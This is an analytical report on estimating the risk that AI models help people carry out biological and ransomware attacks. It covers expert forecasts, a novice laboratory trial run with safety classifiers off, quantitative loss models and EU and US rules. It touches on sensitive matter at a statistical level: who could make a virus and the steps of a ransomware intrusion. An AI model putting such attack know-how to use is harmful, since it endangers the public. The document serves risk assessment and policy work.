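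The institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks produced an even larger gap between groups. Bridget Williams reports that the seven biological-risk experts who completed the final survey gave a median estimate of about 1% for human extinction from a pathogen by 2100. The superforecasters gave 0.012%, about 84 times lower. Yet the two groups gave fairly similar answers about particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons. The experts may have had other routes in mind, or one group may not have reconciled its overall estimate with its estimates for particular routes.

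Williams also reports that forecasters disagreed about which past cases to count. Some wanted to count only confirmed, successful uses of biological weapons. Others wanted to add attempts, or groups that would have used a weapon if they could have got one. Most counted only confirmed, successful uses, which gave a historical rate of zero for most of the questions.

Some of the disagreement is related to experts' fields and ages. Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat* (2015) describes a survey of 59 experts in which biological scientists often thought an attack less likely than other participants did. People over 50 thought it more likely than younger participants did. Older experts may remember different events, but their age is not evidence about what terrorists plan to do.

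### The laboratory trial

Experts disagree about whether a novice with an AI model could do the laboratory work at all. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that can help answer this question. The nonprofit Active Site ran it with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI tools and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

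The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. The staff judging the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

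Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on smaller measures. More of its members succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), they succeeded about six days sooner, and the group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial and estimate that AI raises success at a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People who used the AI models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

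The trial is better evidence of how often novices succeed with AI than of how much AI helps them. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer successes about once in a million trials. If it had been 10%, this would happen about one time in nine. So novices with mid-2025 models seldom complete this work in eight weeks, but AI could still double their chances. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were much lower, which left too few successes to compare.

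Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, because models and people's skill in using them have continued to improve. The trial did not require participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would have to, but it gave them only eight weeks, a limit a real attacker would not have.

### Who predicted the result

Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 respondents what share of each group would complete the core tasks. The last column of the table divides the second figure by the first.

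| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest on both success rates, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant, although the order held in more than 75% of resamplings of the data.

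The groups rank differently on the ratios, although dividing one median by another is a rough measure. The virologists greatly overestimated what novices can do, but they expected AI to add the least in relative terms, which was closer to the result. An AI company deciding on a release needs to know the uplift more than the success rate without AI, so it isn't clear that the superforecasters did best on the part that matters most.

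Three months later, 65 of the respondents learned the result and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range covered by the middle half of the estimates also narrowed sharply. Parry and colleagues think the trial and seeing other people's forecasts both contributed. The second explanation is less reassuring, because people can move towards others' forecasts without learning anything more about the risk.

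The survey also shows how much weight the respondents put on novices. If a future trial found that 25% of people with AI completed the core tasks and only 5% of people without it, a fivefold increase, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. Suppose attempts stayed the same and a share *s* of the risk came from people whose chance of success rose fivefold. Then

0.3% × (1 − *s*) + 0.3% × 5 × *s* = 0.7%,

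which makes *s* one-third. The medians fit a view in which most of the risk comes from somewhere else, such as trained scientists, governments or accidents.

Participants in the trial could use models including o3, which had matched the virologists on the written test. In the 2025 study, the median estimate of risk was five times higher if a model passed that test. But access to the models did not measurably increase the share of novices who completed the laboratory work. The experts had expected a model to pass the test later than one did, and forecasters then overestimated how much the models would help in practice. A company that corrected only the first mistake would have overestimated how much its model helped novices.

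### How long it takes to check the headline number

Suppose one analyst says the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic is 0.3% and another says 1.5%, and both think it is constant. A year without an epidemic has a probability of 99.7% on the first view and 98.5% on the second, so it favours the first only slightly. After ten quiet years the evidence favours 0.3% by about 1.13 to 1. To favour it by 20 to 1, the number of quiet years *n* has to satisfy

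(0.997 ÷ 0.985)ⁿ = 20,

which gives about 247 years. Even if 0.3% is correct, the chance of 247 years without an epidemic is only 48%.

An epidemic would be stronger evidence, favouring 1.5% over 0.3% by 5 to 1. It would take about 133 years without an epidemic to cancel that out. The change respondents made after the trial is even harder to check, since it would take almost 3,000 years without an epidemic to favour 0.2% over 0.3% by 20 to 1. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same for centuries, even though developers release new AI models every few months.

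Researchers can test a forecaster's accuracy across many rare events sooner than they can test her forecast for any one of them. If she gives a 0.3% chance to each of 25 unrelated rare events every year, researchers will have 250 results after ten years, about as many as the calculation requires. Those results would show whether events she rates at 0.3% tend to happen about 0.3% of the time or closer to 1.5%. They would not show that she understands biological attacks as well as the other events.

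*Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes another way to deal with the delay, called reciprocal scoring, in which good forecasters earn points for predicting one another's forecasts. This gives them a reason to take care over questions that nobody can settle for decades. But if they all share a mistaken belief about terrorists, they can still earn full marks by predicting one another correctly.

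### From the question people can check to the one they cannot

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compared participants' accuracy on short-term questions with their estimates of long-term risk and found a correlation close to zero. It used the 38 questions, out of 172 in the institute's 2022 tournament, that had been settled. These covered biological and nuclear weapons, climate technology and progress in AI. Participants' accuracy over three years therefore did not help show which of their long-term estimates to trust.

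Superforecasters and experts scored almost the same, and both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Individuals also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which supports using groups for questions of this kind.

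In the follow-up, the 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone. But a quarter of those 15 gave 0.01% or less, and a quarter gave 0.725% or more. People who agreed about what novices can do in a laboratory still disagreed about the risk by a factor of more than 70.

They may have disagreed about the attempt rate, which the trial did not measure. Even if two analysts agree about laboratory skill, their risk estimates will differ a hundredfold if one expects a serious attempt to make a biological weapon every five years and the other expects one every 500.

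Expertise also helps with some long-range questions and not others. *Long range subjective probability*, by Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023), scored forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about slow changes in the world. The specialists were better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which national borders would change. A good record on one topic may therefore not carry over to another, even when both concern rare events in international politics.

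An organisation that wants to use these forecasts should ask forecasters to estimate each factor separately. It can then give more weight to estimates of laboratory success from people who predicted earlier trials well, and look for other evidence on attempts. Modellers who ask experts for the probability of each step in an attack can do the same. Respondents to the follow-up have already given figures that can be used this way. Their median forecast is that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

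### Numbers and words

Sherman Kent's colleagues disagreed about the meaning of "a serious possibility" without realizing it. Later studies found the same problem among other readers. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), the former CIA analyst Richards Heuer describes an exercise in which 23 NATO officers assigned percentages to phrases from intelligence reports. The officers broadly agreed about "better than even" but differed widely about most of the other phrases, including "highly unlikely".

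David Budescu and colleagues (2009) tested how readers interpret the probability terms in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The panel defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%, but readers took both terms to mean probabilities closer to 50%. Their interpretations also varied with their views on climate change. A company that calls misuse of its model "unlikely" would probably reassure only people who already trust it.

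Numerical forecasts can contain information that is lost when they are rounded to broader verbal categories. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament. They rounded each forecast to a category that matched a verbal expression. This consistently reduced accuracy, even with the seven categories that US intelligence analysts now use, and the best forecasters lost the most.

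This is strong evidence for numbers on questions such as whether a government will fall within six months, but it may not apply to an event with a probability of 0.3%. Forecasters in the tournament answered many questions, soon learned the results and could adjust. Nobody gets that practice with mass-casualty attacks. The usual score also penalises a forecast by the square of its error, so even a tenfold error about a rare event makes little difference. Rounding 65% to 50% adds 0.0225 to the average penalty if 65% was right, while rounding 0.3% to 3% adds only 0.0007 if 0.3% was right.

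But a tenfold error can reverse a decision. Given the earlier break-even probability of 0.4%, a company would release a model if the estimate were 0.3% and hold it back if it were 3%. The lowest category on the US intelligence scale, "almost no chance", covers 1% to 5%, and the scale has no separate words for these two estimates, so using it would lose a distinction the company needs. Friedman and colleagues' results don't show that anyone can draw that distinction reliably.

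People also find it hard to estimate small probabilities. In a discussion of the 2022 tournament's report, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, one of the institute's employees, speaking personally, says that question wording had a surprisingly large effect on the public's estimates of rare risks. People asked for a percentage may think only of numbers between 1 and 99. The employee thought wording had affected the tournament's participants less, because most of its experts had already formed opinions.

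### The case against probabilities of extinction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the use of such numbers in public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. She can point to similar past events, but no past event resembles extinction caused by AI. She can derive the figure from a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but no such theory of AI exists. Or she can offer her own judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

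A good track record could in principle support that judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect systematic overestimation of rare risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one, showing that the first forecaster is better would take around 100 million forecasts with a common scoring rule and around a trillion with another.

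That conclusion depends on the mix of questions. In their example, only one question in 100 has a true probability below 1%, so the second forecaster is nearly always right. If researchers instead asked her about 300 independent one-in-a-million events, she would give each 1%, and almost certainly none would happen. That result would favour a probability of practically zero over her 1% by about 20 to 1. Finding 300 suitable events would take work but is far more feasible than scoring 100 million forecasts.

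Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied that people who reject probabilities still make claims about likelihood, as Narayanan and Kapoor do when they discuss policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible". She also thinks changes in a forecast are informative. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, while published commentators disagreed. The invasion began 13 days later.

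Hickman imagines someone who puts extinction from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-supported cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this person would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the overall estimate. Hickman does not mention this, but it is a good argument for her side, because nobody could have found the mistake if the person had said "very unlikely" each time.

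The objection about similar past events applies only partly to misuse, for the reasons given earlier about groups that sought biological weapons. The objection about theory is also weaker for misuse than for extinction, because researchers can divide an attack into steps and test some of them, but have no comparable way to test a path to extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that evidence hardly moves beliefs about extinction, and cite the tournament, where few people changed their minds. By contrast, 35 of 65 respondents changed their estimate of outbreak risk after the laboratory trial, although most of them had no better information about who might attempt an attack.

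The objection that forecasters lack a track record applies fully to attacks that could kill 100,000 people. It hardly applies to ransomware, where forecasters could learn within months whether they were right. Selection bias is a concern for forecasts of both extinction and misuse. People who fear biological attacks are more likely to become biosecurity experts, and Williams notes that the 2022 tournament recruited some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk.

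Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that if a harm is enormous, even a tiny probability of it can seem to justify drastic action. This matters less for misuse, because an attack with a stated death toll has a limited cost. If the attack would cost $500 billion, a one-in-a-billion chance of it has an expected cost of $500, which would not stop anyone from releasing a model.

Their remaining objection is that a government cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a limit on the open release of AI models, which governments might also impose to prevent misuse. They do not extend this objection to companies, and accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers. An AI company could therefore use a rough estimate of misuse to decide whether to delay its own model, but a legislator seeking to impose the same delay on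 every company would owe the public a better explanation of where the estimate came from.

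## Quantitative models of AI-assisted cyber and biological attacks

An estimate of misuse is easier to explain and dispute if other people can repeat the calculation with their own numbers. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a method they developed at the research organisation SaferAI for building such calculations. They object that AI companies mostly measure their models' capabilities, which are a source of risk, rather than the risk itself. They want a company to be able to claim, for instance, that a model with a given test score would cause more than $1 billion of damage a year, and to state how confident it is.

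### From a test score to an annual loss

In SaferAI's six-step method, analysts first choose a limited number of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. They then break each scenario into attempt rate, success probability and harm, as in the earlier formula, and split the attempt rate into the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker per year. Next they estimate these four factors for attackers who get little or no help from AI.

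The analysts next choose measurements that might indicate how much an AI model helps attackers, such as its score on a hacking test. Experts estimate what each factor would be if attackers had a model with that score, giving a best guess and a range. Finally, a computer draws a value for each factor from these ranges, multiplies the values and repeats the process thousands of times.

The result is a range of possible average annual losses, which reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average rather than variation from year to year. If 5% of the draws exceed $1 billion, the experts' estimates imply a 5% chance that the average annual loss is that high. Estimating the probability of a single exceptionally bad year would require a different calculation.

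*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur who diverts a firm's invoice payments to a state agency that steals weapons designs. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, so that scenario is the best one to follow from start to finish.

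### Ten teams and 2,000 attempts

In this scenario, criminal teams of about ten people attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. They break in through a flaw in internet-facing software, copy the firm's data and encrypt its systems. They demand money to unlock the systems and keep the data private.

Murray and colleagues count the teams by starting with affiliates, criminals who use ransomware that somebody else developed and share the proceeds. LockBit, one of the largest ransomware operations, had 193 affiliates at its peak. Based on this figure, they assume 150 for each of the three biggest operations and 50 for each of five others, or 700 in total. They assume that 200 of the 700 are ten-person teams and that 40% of those teams go after firms of this size. Industry reports suggest that about 40% of attacks combine theft with encryption and that 29% begin with a software flaw. Multiplying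 200 by these three percentages leaves about ten teams.

The number of attempts is harder to find because criminals rarely report failed attacks. Murray and colleagues settle on 200 a year after estimating it in three ways. They get about 150 from a team's working hours, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from the income a team would need to stay motivated.

The estimate of 350 attempted attacks a year per team may be ten times too high. Murray and colleagues estimate that each criminal carries out three or four successful attacks a year, divide by a 10% success rate, and multiply by ten for the team. But part of their evidence is that LockBit had about three victims a year per affiliate, and their count of teams treats some affiliates as groups of ten people. If three or four successes a year is the rate for a whole team, each team makes about 35 attempts a year. Court records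 support the higher figure, since two convicted LockBit affiliates each carried out at least 12 attacks in two or three years, though prosecutors may have caught unusually busy criminals.

To estimate the attack's chance of success, Murray and colleagues use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that divides cyberattacks into 14 kinds of activity. They assign a probability to each of the nine at which the attack could fail: 60% for getting in, 50% for then running malicious code, 70% for then gaining administrator privileges, and so on. Multiplying all nine gives a 6.4% chance of success. Statistics on single steps are rare, so most of these figures are judgements that a cybersecurity expert reviewed.

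The harm has the best evidence. A survey of victims puts the average recovery cost for firms of this size at about $650,000. Around 30% of victims pay a ransom, and the analysts estimate the average payment at $550,000, which adds $165,000 per successful attack. The total is about $0.8 million, and the baseline risk is therefore

10 teams × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million = $102 million a year.

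Murray and colleagues also give 5th and 95th percentiles for their inputs. The last column of this table shows the formula's results when these values are substituted one row at a time.

| Input | Most likely | Low to high | Annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 1 to 40 | $10 million to $410 million |
| Attempts per team | 200 | 75 to 500 | $38 million to $256 million |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 0.1% to 43% | $2 million to $682 million |
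| Harm per success | $0.8 million | $0.35 million to $1.9 million | $45 million to $243 million |

The range for the chance of success looks widest because its low end sets all nine steps to their low values and its high end sets all nine to their high values. If the errors in the steps are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the high end is only about 12 times the low end. Under the same assumption, the high end for total attempts (teams times attempts per team) is about 60 times the low end, so the number of attempts is more uncertain than the chance of success. But an analyst who overestimates criminals' ability at one step may overestimate it at every step. In that case, the high end for the chance of success is almost 390 times the low end, compared with about 270 times for total attempts.

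Multiplying the most likely values also understates the average loss, because several of the ranges stretch much further upwards than downwards. Suppose the low and high values for teams and attempts are firm limits. The formula that Murray and colleagues use for such quantities is

average = (low + 4 × most likely + high) ÷ 6,

which gives 13.5 teams and 229 attempts each. That is about 3,100 attempts a year instead of 2,000.

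### Estimating what AI adds

To estimate the effect of AI on the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For each of these 50 estimates, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then made all 50 estimates again.

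The levels of ability came from two hacking tests. Cybench is a collection of security puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The analysts partly improvised the method for turning scores into levels. The best system with published BountyBench results had found five flaws, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. These ranks add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the analysts treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws, although it had found only two of those, plus three much harder ones. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect.

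A hacking test may also be a poor guide to some of the factors. Murray and colleagues used Cybench to estimate the size of the ransom, although they suspect that the two are only weakly related. They used BountyBench to estimate the number of teams, but experts at the workshop pointed out that the hardest barrier to becoming an affiliate isn't technical. LockBit, for example, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin, and even an AI model that found every flaw in the test would not supply that deposit or a criminal reputation.

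Murray and colleagues used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios because human experts were too scarce. They gave the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity specialists and asked it to answer as each one. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases, and nobody knows which group was more accurate.

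Even the simulated experts' estimates were very uncertain. For attackers with the best AI of late 2025, 90% of their simulated losses fell between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year, a 200-fold range. For AI that could solve the hardest tasks in both tests, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. A few very high figures raised the average of the human panel's estimates above the middle half of the results.

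The calculated risk rose with late-2025 AI in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts plausibly attributed the fall to unreliable AI tools, which can mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from the averaging formula above, which can lower the calculated risk even when an expert has not claimed that AI would reduce anything. Suppose a baseline input has a low of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a high of 60, which gives an average of 16.8. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average drops to 10 and the calculated risk falls by about 40%.

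Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They also assume that attackers get past any safeguards on the AI model, so a company estimating the value of its safeguards would have to add a factor for the chance that they stop an attacker.

### Asking for the total instead

Some critics think experts would give better estimates if they read a description of the AI model and were asked how much damage it would cause in a year. SaferAI's calculations instead multiply factors together, treating them as independent and keeping defences fixed. An expert estimating the total directly can allow for more criminals joining in if attacks become more profitable, and for firms spending more on defence and easy targets running out as losses mount.

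These effects can outweigh the one being studied. If AI raised the chance of success in the ransomware scenario by half, the formula would give a loss of $154 million a year. If the higher profits attracted a fifth more teams, the loss would be $184 million. If firms then improved their defences enough to bring the success rate back to 6.4%, it would be $123 million.

The critics also distrust agreement on narrow questions. If experts agree about every step of an attack but disagree about the overall estimate, they must disagree about how to combine the steps, which the organisers have already decided for them.

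SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about. Experts who give only an overall estimate may be picturing different attacks without realising it, and their answers don't show defenders which step to strengthen. The researchers concede they haven't compared the two approaches, and would like to use direct estimates to check the detailed ones.

Comparing the two methods would not be hard on a question that resolves quickly. One group of experts could forecast next year's number of ransomware victims directly, while another estimated the factors behind it and combined them. Until somebody does this, splitting up the estimate is better supported as a way to find disagreements than as a way to get an accurate total.

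### A lone attacker and an epidemic

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models a much rarer event, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Righetti works at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance. The model excludes state weapons programmes and agents such as anthrax that would need a separate analysis.

Righetti estimates that, with no further safeguards, an AI system that passed two tests would raise the yearly probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. In the first test, a controlled trial, the system would have to enable an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. In the second, it would have to help people produce attack plans that an expert panel judged satisfactory.

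The model groups people by training. These are its central values for how many people are in each group, how many could make a virus in a laboratory, and how many would try.

| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make a virus, before AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Able to make a virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
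| Would try each year, before AI | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try each year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

The remaining factors are the chance that someone stops the attacker, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic (about 20%) and the number of deaths if it does (about 2.5 million).

Multiplying the first three factors gives roughly one attempt by a capable person every 59 years before AI and one every five years with it. About 70% of the increase comes from science and engineering graduates. Roughly half of the increase depends on the assumption that AI doubles the willingness of everyone without a biology PhD to try. These figures are approximate because multiplying a simulation's central values may not give exactly its headline result.

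Righetti drew on past cases of bioterrorism, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts. None of these sources is enough to measure an attempt rate of 0.03 per million a year. At that rate, the 200,000 graduates who could make a virus before AI would make one attempt every 167 years on average. At three times that rate, they would make one about every 56 years, and a few decades of records would hardly be enough to distinguish the two rates. The share of graduates who could make a virus is easier to test, and the laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found no measurable rise among novices.

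Righetti's 90% ranges are wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% a year before AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1% and 0.6%, close to Righetti's, but they could see his figures, which may have kept their estimates near his.

Righetti converts the probabilities into deaths, which rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. He values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion, and notes that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The reviewers' estimates look similar but imply only 6,000 extra deaths, or $50 billion at the same value per death, which is below the $100 billion limit.

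The choice between median and mean matters even more. Righetti's central figures are medians, but a decision-maker who wants to minimise expected harm should use means. The ranges around the medians are very lopsided (1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year with AI). If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that vary over several orders of magnitude, the mean is about four times the median, and expected deaths would be about 8,000 a year before AI and 58,000 with it.

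A company can still make some decisions with such a wide range. At Righetti's value per death, an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people costs about $21 trillion. A release worth $2 billion, as in the earlier example, would then break even at an added risk of about 0.01 percentage points. The low ends of Righetti's two ranges differ by 0.13 percentage points, 13 times as much, so a company that caused the whole increase should not release the model. The release would be worth more than its expected harm only if the death toll were also near its low end of 100,000, where the break-even point is 0.24 percentage points. The company would have a better case for release if rival models already gave people the same help, because its own model would then add less risk.

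### Records of actual misuse

Counts of real incidents could in principle replace some of these judgements. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) drew on more than 12,000 cyber incidents involving AI, according to Murray and colleagues' paper on the method. To turn that count into an attempt rate, an analyst would need to know what period the incidents covered and how many others went undetected.

Calculating the success rate of attacks requires counting the failed attempts too. Suppose 3,000 of 12,000 recorded incidents succeeded, which is 25%. If another 36,000 failed attempts went unrecorded, the true rate is about 6%. To estimate how much AI raises the success rate, an analyst would also need the rate for similar criminals who attacked similar targets without AI. AI companies can see what people ask their models for, but often can't see what they do with the answers.

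The estimated success rate of an attack depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Murray and colleagues found one report of 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022. If about 3,000 people carry out such attacks, each would have to make around 160,000 attempts a year, or more than 400 a day. That total may include every fraudulent email or automated scan. With three or four successes a year, each person's success rate would be about 0.002%, compared with 6.4% in the ransomware model.

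Both pairs of figures can describe the same number of successful attacks, but an analyst who takes the attempt rate from one source and the success rate from another can produce a misleading estimate. Combining 160,000 attempts per person with a 6.4% success rate, for example, would give more than 10,000 successful attacks per person each year.

Rodriguez and colleagues look for steps that take up at least 10% of the resources an attack needs, then measure how much AI reduces the resources those steps take. This can show a company where its model helps attackers most. They don't estimate the attempt rate, so predicting how many more attacks to expect would also require an estimate of how criminals respond when attacks take fewer resources.

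### Checking the models against results

In the paper on the method, Murray and colleagues argue that numbers make a model easier to test. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and losses stay flat, analysts know to look for a mistake. Murray and colleagues admit that little data exists so far on harm directly traceable to AI.

Smaller increases would be hard to detect. According to the surveys behind the ransomware model, the average ransom payment rose 2.6-fold in one year and halved in another, so a doubling caused by AI could go unnoticed. Because the model holds defences fixed, flat losses might mean either that AI helped criminals less than expected or that firms protected themselves better.

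Murray and colleagues made one rough check on their baseline. The model implies ransom income of about $20 million a year for its ten teams, or 100 people. If all 3,000 people in the trade earned the same, the total would be $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that a blockchain-analysis company reported for 2024. This gives some reassurance about the income per criminal, but it doesn't check the separate factors, since twice as many attempts with half the success rate would give the same income. It also doesn't test any of the estimates of what AI adds.

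### Comparisons between options

Murray and colleagues think their results are more useful for comparisons than as absolute figures. This is right when the most uncertain input affects both options equally. Suppose one safeguard would halve the chance of success in the ransomware scenario and another would cut the number of attempts by a fifth. The first prevents more harm whether there is one team or 40, so a company choosing between them doesn't need to know the number of teams.

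But like the Department of Homeland Security's relative figures, this comparison can't show whether a safeguard is worth buying. Halving the chance of success saves about $51 million a year if there are ten teams but only $5 million if there is one, so a safeguard that costs $20 million a year is worth buying only in the first case.

Comparing an AI model with the baseline is less reliable than comparing two safeguards. The number of existing teams cancels out, but the effect of AI does not, and human and simulated experts' estimates of that effect differed by more than a factor of ten. The comparison fails for a new kind of attack. If amateurs have never attacked a particular kind of industrial plant, the baseline is zero, so the added risk can't be expressed as a multiple of it.

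Comparing cyber and biological attacks also requires absolute figures for both. The ransomware scenario covers ten teams out of about 700 affiliates and leaves out most other cybercrime. Comparing its losses with Righetti's $100 billion would make cyberattacks look trivial, mainly because the scenario is so narrow.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends a trigger for action that does not depend on its dollar estimate of cyber damage. Its cyber model starts from annual damage of $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and uses parameters that the paper describes as its authors' priors, meaning beliefs they held before seeing data. If an AI model increased that damage by a hypothetical 1%, the added loss could range from $1 billion to $10 billion. An error in the $500 billion figure would not change the trigger. The trigger still needs a separate justification,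 because the dollar model can't provide one. For biological attacks, the proposal finds the evidence too limited to set a floor.

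## Likelihoods and capability thresholds in laws and developers' policies

Quantitative models can't yet give a reliable annual figure for cyber or biological misuse, but laws in the EU and California already require developers of the most capable AI models to assess these risks. The laws treat likelihood as part of risk but don't require companies to express it as a number.

### What the laws require

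The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Product-safety standards use much the same definition. Ziosi and colleagues note that general business standards define risk more loosely, as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10 trillion trillion calculations.

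Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its chapter on large-scale risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to estimating the probability and severity of harm in any adequate format. The chapter's examples include a single word such as "moderate", an "unlikely" probability paired with a "high" impact, and a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros. A signatory could therefore call a biological attack unlikely without specifying whether that means 10% or 0.01%.

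Signatories must decide whether a risk is acceptable using tiers based on what a model can do, and they may add risk estimates to these tiers. For the risks that the Code singles out, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, they can't replace the tiers with another kind of criterion, such as a numerical risk threshold. They must also justify why their tiers keep the risk acceptable. This requires some view of likelihood, because two models with the same abilities carry different risks if one has weaker safeguards or attracts more attackers.

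California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It sets no minimum probability for a risk to count as material. It also requires large developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities.

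The Californian definition includes expert-level help with a biological weapon, but it counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A $2 billion attack in which a criminal directs the model at every step therefore seems to fall outside the definition. The definition also excludes information that people can find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. This partly settles the earlier problem of choosing a baseline, because it means the baseline includes textbooks but not rival chatbots.

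New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025, the RAISE Act, which would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. Neither state requires companies to give a numerical probability.

### The first EU information requests

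On August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

In late August the European Commission sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another set, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. The announced topics don't include numerical estimates of misuse, but an official checking a company's risk analysis could ask for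 them.

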